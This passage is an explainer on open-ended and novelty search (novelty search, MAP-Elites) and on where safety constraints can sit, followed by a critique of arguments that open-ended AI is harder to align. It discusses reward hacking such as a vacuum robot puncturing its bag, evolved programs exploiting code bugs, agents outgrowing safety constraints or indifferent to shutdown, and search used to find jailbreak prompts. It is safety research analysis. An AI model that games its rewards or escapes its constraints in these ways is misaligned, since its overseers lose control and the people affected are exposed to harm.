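# Constraining open-ended search: how safety limits are placed on processes that look for novelty

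## What open-ended search is and where a constraint can be placed

Open-ended search is a family of computational methods that keep producing new candidates without a fixed final goal. A candidate is an item the search generates and evaluates, such as a robot controller, an image, a task or a program. The idea developed in the field of artificial life, where researchers try to reproduce in software the continual inventiveness of biological evolution. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to invent training tasks, write programs and improve AI agents. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrasted it with directed search, where a designer specifies a formal objective and an algorithm adjusts parameters to meet it. The designer of an open-ended search has less control, setting the conditions under which candidates arise and reproduce,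 and the products may have little visible connection with those conditions. Ecoffet and colleagues asked whether and how such a search can be constrained so that its products are safe. Any constraint has to act on a particular step of the search, and what it can achieve depends on which step that is.

### Searching for an objective and searching for novelty

Most search algorithms score each candidate by how close it comes to a goal. In evolutionary computation this score is called fitness. The fittest candidates reproduce with random changes, and the cycle repeats. The method works as long as small improvements in the score lead to the goal. In a 2008 conference paper, *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley argued that such improvements often do not lead to ambitious goals. The score may favour candidates that move into a dead end,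 where the population gets stuck. Computer scientists call such an objective deceptive.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the fuller account, illustrates the point with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when one pulls one's fingers apart. To escape, one must first push the fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress. Teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk has the same difficulty. An objective that rewards distance will favour the robot that falls farthest forward. A robot that has begun to swing its legs rhythmically, as walking requires, also falls over and gets no reward for the leg movement.

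Their remedy was to drop the objective and reward each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tried this on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends run close to the goal. They used the same evolutionary algorithm throughout (NEAT, which starts from small neural networks and gradually adds parts to them) and changed only the reward. On the harder of two mazes, rewarding novelty solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 when they rewarded nearness to the goal and 4 when they selected parents at random. In the walking task, robots from novelty search covered an average of 4.04 metres over 50 runs, compared with 2.88 metres for those bred for distance.

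Lehman and Stanley chose these tasks because they expected them to be deceptive, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. When they removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could wander off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search in 2. A robot outside the maze can always stop somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains. This kind of search therefore already works within constraints, and may need them to make progress.

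### One cycle of novelty search

The cycle begins when the algorithm generates candidates, by copying parents with random changes. It runs each one and records a behaviour descriptor, the list of measured features by which it will compare candidates. For the maze robot this was just the position where the robot stopped, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes counted as the same. The algorithm then compares the descriptor with those of the current population and of an archive, the stored set of earlier candidates. The result is the novelty score, the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours:

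ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and dist is the designer's chosen measure of behavioural difference.

In an invented example, k is 3 and the archive holds four robots that stopped at (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 1). The example leaves out the current population. Robot A now stops at (0, 3) and robot B at (12, 9).

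| Candidate | Distance to (0, 0) | to (0, 4) | to (4, 3) | to (6, 1) | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at (0, 3) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6.3 | (1 + 3 + 4) / 3 ≈ 2.7 |
| B at (12, 9) | 15 | 13 | 10 | 10 | (10 + 10 + 13) / 3 = 11 |

The algorithm then stores some of the candidates in an archive. In the original version, a candidate enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 3 admits B but not A. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes that other implementations add candidates picked at random. Finally, the algorithm selects the highest-scoring candidates as parents, so B will have more offspring than A.

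Storing B lowers the score of later robots that stop at the same place, which keeps the search moving. A second robot that stops at (12, 9) has neighbours at distances 0, 10 and 10 and scores about 6.7. If each robot that stops there enters the archive, a third scores about 3.3 and a fourth scores 0. In their 2008 experiments, Lehman and Stanley used 15 neighbours and an archive threshold that fell when no candidate had entered for 2,500 evaluations and rose when more than four had. The score does not depend on whether B's behaviour was good, useless or harmful. A robot that never leaves the start and one that reaches the goal are equally acceptable, provided each is far from its neighbours.

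### Quality-diversity search and stepping stones

Pure novelty search does not select for performance. Quality-diversity search does, by keeping the best candidate found in each of many behavioural niches. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, is usually cited to a preliminary draft, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid, then looks for the best performer in each cell, such as the fastest robot that is tall and heavy or the fastest that is tall and light.

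MAP-Elites starts with a batch of random candidates and files each in the cell that matches its descriptor. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of the candidate there, runs the copy and finds the cell where it belongs. If that cell is empty, the algorithm stores the copy there. If not, the copy replaces the current candidate only if it performs better. *DEI* (2026) still calls MAP-Elites the canonical quality-diversity algorithm and uses it to evolve small programs that compete for memory.

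The grid therefore serves as both archive and breeding population, and there is no novelty score. When a candidate behaves like an earlier one but performs better, MAP-Elites replaces the earlier one, whereas novelty search does not reward the improvement. The two families are not sharply separated, however. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) describes quality-diversity algorithms that use the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours instead of a grid.

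Both families keep candidates that an ordinary optimiser would discard, because some may be stepping stones, which are candidates of little use in themselves whose descendants turn out to matter. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) gives the example of a precursor to wings, which a search for better performance discards because it does not yet improve anything. Mouret and Clune found some direct evidence of stepping stones when they traced the full ancestry of four randomly chosen elites in one experiment. The lines of descent passed through many distant regions of the grid. Four lineages is a small sample, but they report that a later study in another domain found the same.

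Stepping stones make a search harder to constrain. Removing a candidate also removes all its descendants, and nobody can predict what those would have been. A harmless candidate may also be a stepping stone to a harmful one.

### What counts as open-ended

Lehman and Stanley defined open-endedness simply as the continual production of novelty. They conceded that this admits some dull cases, such as a maze search that continues long after reaching the goal and produces robots that stop in slightly different places. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter definition based on an observer. A system is open-ended for that observer if its outputs remain both novel and learnable. They are novel if, however much the observer has learned by a given moment, some later output will be harder to predict than the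 ones before it. They are learnable if seeing more past outputs makes the observer better at predicting later ones.

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition because the noise stops surprising an observer who has learned its statistics. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels fails the second because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. In the paper's example, a machine that keeps designing new aircraft is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs, or for an alien who already knows all about them. A system can also stop being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues judge that AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated three-dimensional tasks, stayed open-ended for about a month of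 training before the novelty levelled off.

The observer-based definition measures novelty by the failure of an observer's predictions, whereas the novelty score measures distance between descriptors that a designer chose. A search can therefore have a high novelty score even when observers can predict its results. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the observer-based definition and builds a safety argument on it.

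### Gates and penalties

A constraint can be a gate or a penalty. A gate excludes any candidate that fails it, however novel the candidate is. A penalty lowers a failing candidate's score, but enough novelty can outweigh the penalty.

Suppose the designer of the maze search wants robots to keep away from the area around (12, 9), where B stopped. A gate rejects B however high its score. A penalty of 5 lowers B's score from 11 to 6, which is still above A's 2.7, so B reproduces. Only a penalty above 8.3 would put B below A. The designer can calculate a penalty that no candidate could overcome if walls or physics limit the possible descriptors. Without such limits, as in the maze without its outer walls, a candidate can in principle move far enough away to outweigh any fixed penalty.

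A gate treats a near miss like a gross violation, so it gives the search no information about which changes would make a candidate safer. It also cuts off every lineage that would have passed through unsafe candidates on its way to an acceptable one. A penalty lets such lineages continue. Both methods depend on the test that decides which candidates fail, and an unsafe candidate that passes the test keeps its full score under either method.

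### The places where a constraint can sit

*Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes a common way of dividing quality-diversity algorithms into a container, which holds the solutions found so far, and a selection operator, which picks the parents. Constraints can be placed on either part, on the other steps of the cycle, on the environment in which candidates run, and at the point where products leave the search. Hughes and colleagues see opportunities for safety methods at every stage where people and AI systems create knowledge and pass it on, but they regard directing such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended as an unsolved problem.

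The generator is whatever produces new candidates, such as random mutation or a language model that rewrites a program. Restricting it rules out anything it can no longer express, but permitted parts can still combine to produce harmful behaviour. Mouret and Clune stress that a complex process may lie between a candidate's written description and its behaviour, and that one cannot know in advance which descriptions lead to which behaviours.

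A designer can also leave a feature out of the descriptor. The search then stops rewarding variety in that feature, but candidates can still vary in it, and the search keeps no record when they do. This choice can have large side effects. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, robots in quite different parts of the maze looked alike, and novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Grouping nearby positions into grid cells did little damage except with the coarsest grids. Lehman and Stanley's interpretation is that a descriptor does harm when it hides the stepping stones, and no one has a list of those.

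A deduction from the novelty score makes unsafe regions less rewarding, but it cannot stop a candidate whose novelty exceeds the deduction. Quality-diversity algorithms also score performance, and the deduction can be applied to that score. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) does this in a MAP-Elites variant that arranges objects on a robot's workspace. Layouts that break the rules lose points in the objective, which makes them less likely to enter the archive. In default MAP-Elites, however, an empty cell accepts the first candidate that reaches it, no matter how low its score, so a penalised candidate can hold a cell until a better one replaces it.

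Admission to the archive is the natural place for a gate. A test there keeps out candidates that fail, but it cannot undo what they did while running, because the search has to run a candidate before judging it. *EliteReplay* (2026), a method for collecting varied solutions to the questions on which a language model trains, admits only solutions that a verifier accepts. In MAP-Elites, a candidate kept out of the archive can have no offspring. In novelty search it still can, because parents also come from the current population. Novelty search also uses the archive as its record of explored behaviours, so barring a candidate can leave the search rewarding the same behaviour as new. If the designer bars B from the archive and changes nothing else, the next robot to stop at (12, 9) scores 11 again, unless others in the current population happen to be near it.

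A constraint on the choice of parents stops a failing candidate from having descendants, but it cannot stop a safe parent from having an unsafe child. The strict form is a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that a candidate must pass before it may reproduce. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses a milder form, in which candidates that achieve the task have priority as parents. Other candidates can still be chosen, so this works more like a penalty than a gate.

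Walls, a simulator's limits or a software sandbox can enclose the environment where candidates run. If these barriers have no gaps, they stop a candidate from affecting anything outside during its evaluation, but they don't stop it from doing harm after someone takes it out and uses it. Gaps matter more in a search for novelty than under a fixed objective, because everything beyond a gap is new and the novelty score rewards reaching it. The maze with two missing walls is a mild example. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al.) collects reports of evolution experiments in which the results exposed hidden bugs in the researchers' code or satisfied the literal wording of a request in a way no one had foreseen.

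The last place to put a constraint is a filter on what is released. The filter can keep unsafe products from reaching users if it detects them, but it has no effect on what candidates do inside the search. The search loses no stepping stones, because the candidates the filter blocks stay in the archive. They therefore keep producing offspring, which also reach the filter.

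## The argument that the products of open-ended search are harder to align

A system is aligned if it pursues what its designers intend. Designers often fail to achieve this even when they train the system on an explicit objective. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that open-ended search may make alignment harder still, because the designer influences the products only indirectly. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on the products becoming ever harder to predict. The version revised for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. The two arguments need to be examined separately, because the one from indirectness can hold even if the one from unpredictability fails.

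### From the designer's intention to the agent's behaviour

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an open-ended search has something like a goal. One is the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter wants, such as solving a practical problem, studying open-endedness for its own sake or creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities about as broad as a human's. This objective includes safety even if the experimenter never mentions it, since people who want a useful machine rarely want it to do harm.

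The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. In directed search they are nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective, so someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Such a translation can go wrong, as in the paper's example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its bag so it can collect the same dirt forever. Even then, the reward is related to the goal. In open-ended search the explicit incentives may have no visible connection with what the experimenter wants. They reflect a guess about which creative forces will lead to many products, including one that meets the ideal objective. A researcher who hopes to reach AGI by imitating biological evolution would reward organisms for surviving and reproducing, and wait for intelligence to evolve.

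Agent incentives are the drives that agents in effect follow, and they exist only when the search produces agents that can learn. They can differ from the explicit incentives, just as the explicit incentives can differ from the ideal objective. The paper's example is hunger, which led human ancestors to take in energy and so helped them survive and reproduce. In rich countries, hunger now contributes to obesity, and more people there die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

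Each level has its own kind of failure. A gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives is a specification problem, as with the vacuum cleaner. AI safety researchers call it a robustness problem when agents enter an environment that differs from the one where their drives arose, as with hunger. Agent incentives also raise assurance problems, such as whether anyone can work out what an evolved agent is doing, or whether it is indifferent to being switched off. Inspection would be especially laborious if the search invented its own kinds of neural network. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the task to reverse-engineering the human brain, which neuroscientists have not yet managed.

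Directed search can suffer from all three kinds of failure, but on this account they are harder to correct in open-ended search. The designer of a directed search can look for the fault in the reward and edit it, while the designer of an open-ended search can only change the conditions and see what follows, much like the regulator of an economy or an agency that funds research. Even a small change may pass through many generations of interacting agents before it affects a product, and by then its effects may be impossible to foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that safety problems "may be more challenging" in open-ended search than in directed search.

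They also acknowledge that such a search may have higher-level regularities. One experiment they suggest would look for these by running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies ended up in similar places, a designer could use that regularity to guide the search. Earlier researchers had studied the role of chance in evolutionary algorithms, but not with safety in mind.

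The argument seems sound, though it applies to some searches more than others. Unlike pure novelty search, MAP-Elites rewards performance, so its explicit incentives include part of the ideal objective. The indirect link between incentives and objective is also a reason to expect difficulty, but Ecoffet and colleagues do not measure how much difficulty it causes.

### Biological evolution as a case study

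Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution to illustrate how the three levels can diverge. They suppose that evolution's ideal objective was to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive, to survive and reproduce, has no apparent connection with that objective, yet human intelligence was among the results. Human drives then diverged from the explicit incentive. Sexual desire used to lead to children, but people now use birth control to satisfy it without having them.

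Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of this divergence was good, although researchers who try to align an agent's incentives with their own would ordinarily treat it as a warning. Reason first helped people to survive, but it also lets them ask where their desires come from and whether those desires are worth following. People have built cultures and institutions that serve purposes other than leaving as many descendants as possible. If they had organised society strictly for reproduction, they would have eliminated love, justice, creativity and intellectual life as inefficiencies. Ecoffet and colleagues infer that it may be desirable for the agents in an open-ended search to "transcend" the incentives that produced them.

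This runs against a standard line of thought in AI safety. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate it with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the planet to do it. The example depends on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of ability can go together with any goal, however trivial. They accept that someone could probably build such a machine. Safety researchers usually conclude that a powerful agent needs an objective that fully captures human interests, because an agent bound to a slightly wrong one may do something disastrous. An agent that could see that its objective was trivial and drop it would avoid that particular disaster.

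The case study supports a weaker claim than this. Evolution had no ideal objective. Ecoffet and colleagues assign it one in hindsight, and the people who judge that it was met are themselves products of evolution. Any species able to reflect on its goals would presumably approve of them. The designer of an open-ended search stands outside the process and has no such assurance that its products will share the designer's values. Other species are in roughly the designer's position relative to humans, and many have fared badly as a result.

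An agent that can outgrow its incentives may also outgrow a safety constraint, if the constraint is one of those incentives. Its safety would then depend partly on the values it reaches through its own reflection. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether such agents would share human values or recognise the moral worth of human beings. They suggest that the answer may depend partly on whether moral realism, the view that ethical rules can be objective truths, is correct. If it is, reasoning agents are perhaps more likely to reach the same moral judgements as people. But philosophers dispute moral realism, and even if it is true, an agent might recognise what is right and have no inclination to do it.

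There is also only one history of life to learn from. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if evolution were run again, human-level intelligence would probably not appear. Ecoffet and colleagues look at isolated ecosystems, adaptations that arose more than once, and laboratory evolution, and find no clear answer on how repeatable the outcomes are.

### Tame foxes and cane toads

A designer who cannot direct the search might still be able to correct its products afterwards. Ecoffet and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence from animal breeding, which shows that the products of evolution can respond readily to deliberate shaping. People bred wolves for docility and obtained dogs, and a breeding experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations.

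Ecoffet and colleagues contrast this with two interventions that went wrong. An attempt to increase honey production led to the aggressive "killer bees". In Australia, people released cane toads to deal with a problem, but the toads did great ecological damage without affecting that problem. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that we should be humble about predicting what an intervention in a complex ecology will do.

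The two sets of cases are compatible because they test different things. Fox breeders chose the trait they wanted and selected for it in every generation by deciding which animals would mate. This was a directed search that started from a product of evolution, and it gives some hope that designers can shape such a product while they still control its reproduction. Nobody had comparable control over the toads after their release, so they illustrate the risk of releasing a product into an environment that nobody can stop or reset.

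Even the encouraging example of fox breeding may not carry over to software. A breeder can see whether a fox is tame by approaching it, but a program's designer may not think of any test that shows whether the program is safe. Selecting for good test results may then favour programs that pass for reasons other than being safe.

Human innovation is the other source of evidence. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study what they like and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The controlled society would probably make much less progress, but the free one might also publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. Real research communities have looked for something in between. Computer security researchers, for example, try to disclose flaws responsibly.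 Ecoffet and colleagues do not know how far such arrangements would carry over to a computational search, and they leave open whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved.

### The argument from unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues begin with the observer-based definition of open-endedness, which they take from Hughes and colleagues. The observer has a model, Mₜ, that has learned from all outputs up to time t. The loss L(Mₜ, A) measures how badly this model predicts an output A, and E stands for the average over anything random. A system is novel if, for every t and every later time t′, there is a still later time t\* such that

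E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ′)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ\*)]

It is learnable if, for all t < t′ < t\*,

E[L(Mₜ, Aₜ\*)] > E[L(Mₜ′, Aₜ\*)]

Novelty holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time t, whereas learnability holds the output fixed while the observer sees more of what comes before it.

In the 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues restate novelty in terms of probability. They observe that for loss functions such as cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual output), a lower loss means a higher probability, and they conclude that some later output always has a lower expected probability. That doesn't strictly follow, because averaging logarithms is different from averaging probabilities. Suppose the model always gives an earlier output a probability of 1/8, which is a loss of 3 bits. It gives a later output a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/512 the other half, for losses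 of 1 and 9 bits and an average of 5. The later output has the higher expected loss, but its expected probability is about 0.25, twice that of the earlier one. The slip is minor, since the argument can be made entirely in terms of loss.

Sheth and colleagues imagine a system that makes ever more novel scientific discoveries, some of them dangerous, such as the recipe for a new virus. When the system starts running, people cannot foresee its later discoveries, so they cannot tell whether these will be safe. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, so people would at least know that it tends towards behaviour with a high reward. Sheth and colleagues hold that open-ended systems have no such objective that people could use to predict their behaviour.

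The ICML version adds an estimate of risk made at time t and a condition for when certification fails, meaning that an observer cannot vouch for the safety of future outputs. Both terms of the condition use the estimate made at time t, so it compares forecasts with forecasts. If an observer expects one output in a thousand to be harmful when the real figure is one in twenty, the condition will not reveal the mistake. It describes the observer's knowledge, and showing how dangerous the system is requires a further argument.

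The argument's conclusion also depends partly on how safety is defined. In the 2025 version, Sheth and colleagues define it as the ability to identify, assess and mitigate risks. They reject definitions that count errors, because nobody can list in advance the errors of a system that keeps doing new things. Their definition is reasonable for an engineer, but it means that a system whose risks people cannot assess counts as unsafe even if it never harms anyone.

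### How unpredictable an open-ended system has to be

The definition requires a fixed observer's error to rise as the observer looks further ahead, but it does not specify by how much, or whether an observer who keeps watching can keep up. Three invented formulas for the error, all of which satisfy both conditions, show the range of possibilities. In each, t is the last output the observer has seen and T is the output to be predicted.

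| Prediction error | Output 11, after seeing 10 | Output 100, after seeing 10 | Output 100, after seeing 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 2T − t | 12 | 190 | 101 |
| 1 + 1/t − 1/T | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

If the error is T − t, long-range forecasts become useless, but an overseer who has seen every output so far always predicts the next one equally well, so checking each candidate as it appears might work indefinitely. If the error is 2T − t, even the next output becomes harder and harder to predict, and an overseer who has seen every output still falls behind. With the last formula, the system is formally open-ended, but because the error never reaches 2, it is hardly less predictable in the long run than at the start.

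Only a system like the one in the middle row is too unpredictable to check step by step. Sheth and colleagues say little about which kind real systems resemble, and the definition does not settle the question. Hughes and colleagues note that if the outputs become too complex for people to understand, people can no longer learn from them, and the system stops being open-ended for human observers. Such a system may still be more dangerous than before.

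### Whether unpredictable outputs mean unpredictable harm

Even if a system's outputs become much harder to predict, the harm they do may not become harder to predict. To forecast harm, an observer needs to know only the features of an output that affect harm, and the novelty may lie in other features.

A system could endlessly write new programs in a small language for arithmetic. The programs may be of any length, and each may use functions that earlier programs defined. Someone who has read the first 50 will find program 60 harder to predict than program 51, because it may use functions from programs 51 to 59. Reading those nine makes program 60 easier to predict. If this pattern continues, the system is both novel and learnable. But the language has no commands for using a network, opening a file or controlling a device. The interpreter stops each program after a fixed time, and nobody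 uses the results. An observer at time t can therefore correctly predict that program 1,000,000 will harm nobody outside the system, without having any idea what it will compute.

Hughes and colleagues give a real example, although they use it for another purpose. By their definition, AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go better than any human, is open-ended for human experts. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised them. People improved by studying its play, and it went on to find strategies that beat those who had studied it. This did not make it dangerous, because everything new it produced was a move on a board.

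Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that the simulated worlds used in research on evolving robots are nearly always closed and contain little, perhaps some walls, a light switch and a few tokens to collect. Harmful side effects are often "impossible by definition" because the simulation contains nothing of value to damage.

Predictability is no guarantee of safety either. A machine that printed the recipe for the same nerve agent every morning would be perfectly predictable.

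The inference from novelty to unpredictable harm holds if we add the premise that the system is novel in its harmful features. In the definition used by Hughes and colleagues, the observer decides which features of an output matter by choosing a loss function. Suppose an observer chooses a loss that measures only errors in predicting harm. If the system is novel for this observer, harm becomes harder to predict as the observer looks further ahead. The arithmetic programs would not be novel for this observer, because the loss would always be zero. Whether a given system is novel in its harmful features depends on the system and cannot be settled from the definition of open-endedness.

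The counterexample is limited in practice because it assumes that the interpreter has no flaws for a search for novelty to exploit and that nobody uses the results. If chemists follow the outputs, the system has access to the world through the chemists, and the virus recipe becomes possible again. A simulation that is harmless while it runs can also produce an agent that fails when people transfer it to reality, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from such transfers.

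A closed system is also of limited use. Hughes and colleagues note that self-play like AlphaGo's cannot by itself lead to discoveries that combine knowledge from different fields. They say the danger grows when an open-ended system acts directly in an environment, and that the state-of-the-art systems they knew of in 2024 worked in narrow simulations. The systems that most worry Sheth and colleagues are meant to do science, write software and act over long periods. Some of the new things these systems produce could plausibly concern harm. However, this concern is about breadth and outside access, so it would also apply to a broad system with such access that was not open-ended.

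### What else the alignment claim needs

Sheth and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that their condition on alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, but also needs assumptions about what kind of system is running. The same is true of most of the seven risks they list, as the table shows. The last column assesses their reasons and does not come from their paper.

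| Risk | Their reason | What it needs besides novelty and learnability |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | A fixed observer predicts later outputs less well | Nothing for outputs; for harm, novelty in features that bear on harm |
| Loss of control | There is no clear objective, and earlier guidance goes out of date | The absence of an objective |
| Misalignment | Goals shift as the system evolves and its parts interact | A system that has goals and keeps changing them |
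| Poor traceability | Outcomes are hard to reproduce or attribute | An environment that nobody can record and replay |
| Wasted resources | Long runs bring uncertain returns | High costs per run |
| Harm to society | New results arrive faster than institutions adapt | Wide release |
| Trade-offs | Safety, speed and novelty conflict | A limit on how fast people can check outputs |

Loss of control fits the definition of open-endedness poorly. Sheth and colleagues distinguish open-ended AI from reinforcement learning by its lack of an explicit objective. But AlphaGo is open-ended under the definition they adopt, and it has an objective, which is to win. A system can therefore produce novel and learnable outputs and still have an objective. The lack of an objective is typical of novelty search and much artificial life research, where it raises the problem of indirectness that Ecoffet and colleagues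 describe.

Traceability depends even more on circumstances. The worry is that nobody can recreate the intermediate states of the system and its environment, so nobody can find out why a particular product appeared. This is a serious obstacle for a system that learns from the internet or from its users. An experimenter with a closed simulation can store the random numbers and rerun the whole search, although the causes may still be hard to understand. Sheth and colleagues use FunSearch, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, to illustrate how much computation a search can take. It needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. Heavy computation is more a reason to doubt that a search is worth running than to think its products are dangerous.

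The strongest of these points is that a system can become misaligned over time. If its goals change while it runs, a test it passed last month may be weak evidence of how it will behave today. If it consists of several agents, even those with no harmful goals may end up able to keep up with the rest only by harming others. Both problems arise when designers let a system change itself or its surroundings without checking it again. They don't depend on whether the system surprises an observer, and would arise even if its changes followed a published schedule.

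*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) gives a related but more basic reason than surprise. It considers possible future systems that could extend both their concepts and the standards by which they evaluate results. The paper argues that the mechanism making such a system open-ended would also make it difficult to constrain. If the safety constraint is one of those standards, the system may revise it too. This objection would not apply to a constraint the system cannot change, such as a barrier around its environment. The paper describes its framework as mainly conceptual and calls for controlled experiments, so its argument justifies investigation but does not yet establish a result.

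### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues claim that an open-ended system faces a three-way trade-off between speed (the rate at which it produces outputs), novelty (how original they are) and safety (how well they respect constraints and avoid harm). In the 2025 version, they write that improving two of these "often compromises the third". In the ICML version, they make the stronger claim that improving any two "necessarily degrades" the third, and that the trade-off is "structural rather than accidental".

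They assert this without deriving it. They describe the three quantities in words, but give no equation connecting them and no argument from the conditions for novelty and learnability. The claim is also false as a general statement. The arithmetic programs are harmless however original they are and however fast the system writes them. Even in a system with real dangers, the trade-off could be unavoidable only after the designers had removed every inefficiency. Until then they might, for example, fix a fault that crashes the simulator, and gain speed without losing novelty or safety.

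A weaker version of the argument can be derived from assumptions about checking. Suppose safety depends on a human reviewer who works eight hours a day and takes ten minutes to check a familiar kind of output but an hour to check an unfamiliar one. The reviewer can check 48 familiar outputs a day but only 8 unfamiliar ones, so if the system produces 48 unfamiliar outputs a day, 40 go unchecked. Its operators can slow it down to 8 a day, ask for more familiar outputs or accept the unchecked ones, which is the trade-off that Sheth and colleagues describe. In this version, the trade-off depends on the reviewer's capacity, so a second reviewer or a quick automatic check would ease it. How much an automatic check helps depends on how well it works on outputs unlike any it has checked before.

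Sheth and colleagues offer one piece of evidence, the case of OpenClaw, a software agent that users can extend with add-on skills. Within 60 days of its launch it reportedly had more than 300,000 users, and a community registry held more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that registry. Sheth and colleagues present this as a possible instance of the tension, with capabilities growing faster than the mechanisms meant to keep them safe. The figures fit that reading, but they fit equally well with the tendency of popular software to attract many contributions of uneven quality. Telling the two explanations apart would require a comparison with a registry that grew more slowly or held skills that were less original, which the paper does not include.

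The practical advice does not depend on the strong claim. Sheth and colleagues want designers to state openly what balance they have chosen and why, and to be stricter where a failure could be severe or irreversible. They accept freer exploration in art and games, and say that creativity itself is not their concern.

### Opposing views

One objection that Sheth and colleagues discuss is that groups of AI agents may develop cooperative behaviour by themselves, so that an open-ended process finds stable and beneficial arrangements without anyone imposing them. They reply that coordination does not prove safety, because agents that cooperate in a controlled experiment may stop doing so over longer periods or with fewer constraints, and collective behaviour can make failures worse. The reply is fair, since agents can coordinate on a harmful plan as easily as on a harmless one, and the objection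 therefore needs evidence about what they coordinate on. The objection does show that emergent behaviour need not be bad, which Ecoffet and colleagues had already argued from the human case.

Others see open-ended search as a source of robustness. Researchers have used MAP-Elites to generate many different prompts that make a language model misbehave, then trained the model to resist them. Lehman had similarly proposed in 2019 that quality-diversity search could produce varied test scenarios and expose rare failures that nobody would otherwise find. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit, but answer that the same mechanisms can also produce failures that are harder to predict once a system evolves beyond its test conditions.

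The objection and the reply are largely about different things. In testing, the open-ended part is a tool that searches for another system's weaknesses, and its products are meant to be harmful inside the test, whereas Sheth and colleagues worry about people deploying the open-ended system itself. Another reason not to rely too much on such tests is that an open-ended system need not explore its whole domain, as Hughes and colleagues note. Other researchers searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and found strategies so simple that amateurs could learn them. Years of surprising play can therefore leave an elementary weakness undiscovered, and a large and varied set of test prompts may also miss one.

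The most sceptical critics agree that open-ended systems are hard to constrain, and conclude that trying is either futile or so restrictive that it destroys what makes them useful. A related objection is that too much caution would delay valuable applications. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want people to analyse the risks early, not to restrict development broadly. Early analysis may prevent both harmful failures and a later overreaction by regulators.

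This is a better answer to the complaint about delay than to the sceptic. If no constraint would work, an early analysis can only show that, and someone must then decide whether to run the system at all. The title of the ICML version implies that such a system should not be deployed until there is an adequate safeguard. The paper's proposed constraints, which include keeping exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe, depend on the sceptic being wrong about at least some systems. The sceptic is wrong about the arithmetic language, because a barrier around its environment protects the outside world without making any program less novel. A system that must act on the world to be useful cannot have so complete a barrier, so its designers would need a constraint that separates harmful novelty from the rest.

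## Minimal criteria: counting novelty only for candidates that pass a test

A simple way to separate acceptable novelty from the rest is to set a test and ignore the novelty of any candidate that fails it. Lehman and Stanley proposed this in 2010 as minimal criteria novelty search. The minimal criterion limits which candidates are chosen as parents. Other researchers have since applied the idea to robot swarms, game maps and simulated houses. None of these experiments concerned safety, but the algorithm would handle an unsafe program the same way it handles an unplayable map. The experiments measured how well novelty search works with such a test and how much variety it loses.

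### The rule and the maze experiments

Plain novelty search easily gets lost in a large space. Biological evolution also explores widely, but an organism has to live long enough to reproduce, though it need not be the best of its kind. Minimal criteria novelty search adds a similar restriction to novelty search. A candidate that meets the criterion receives its usual novelty score, and one that fails receives 0, however new its behaviour is.

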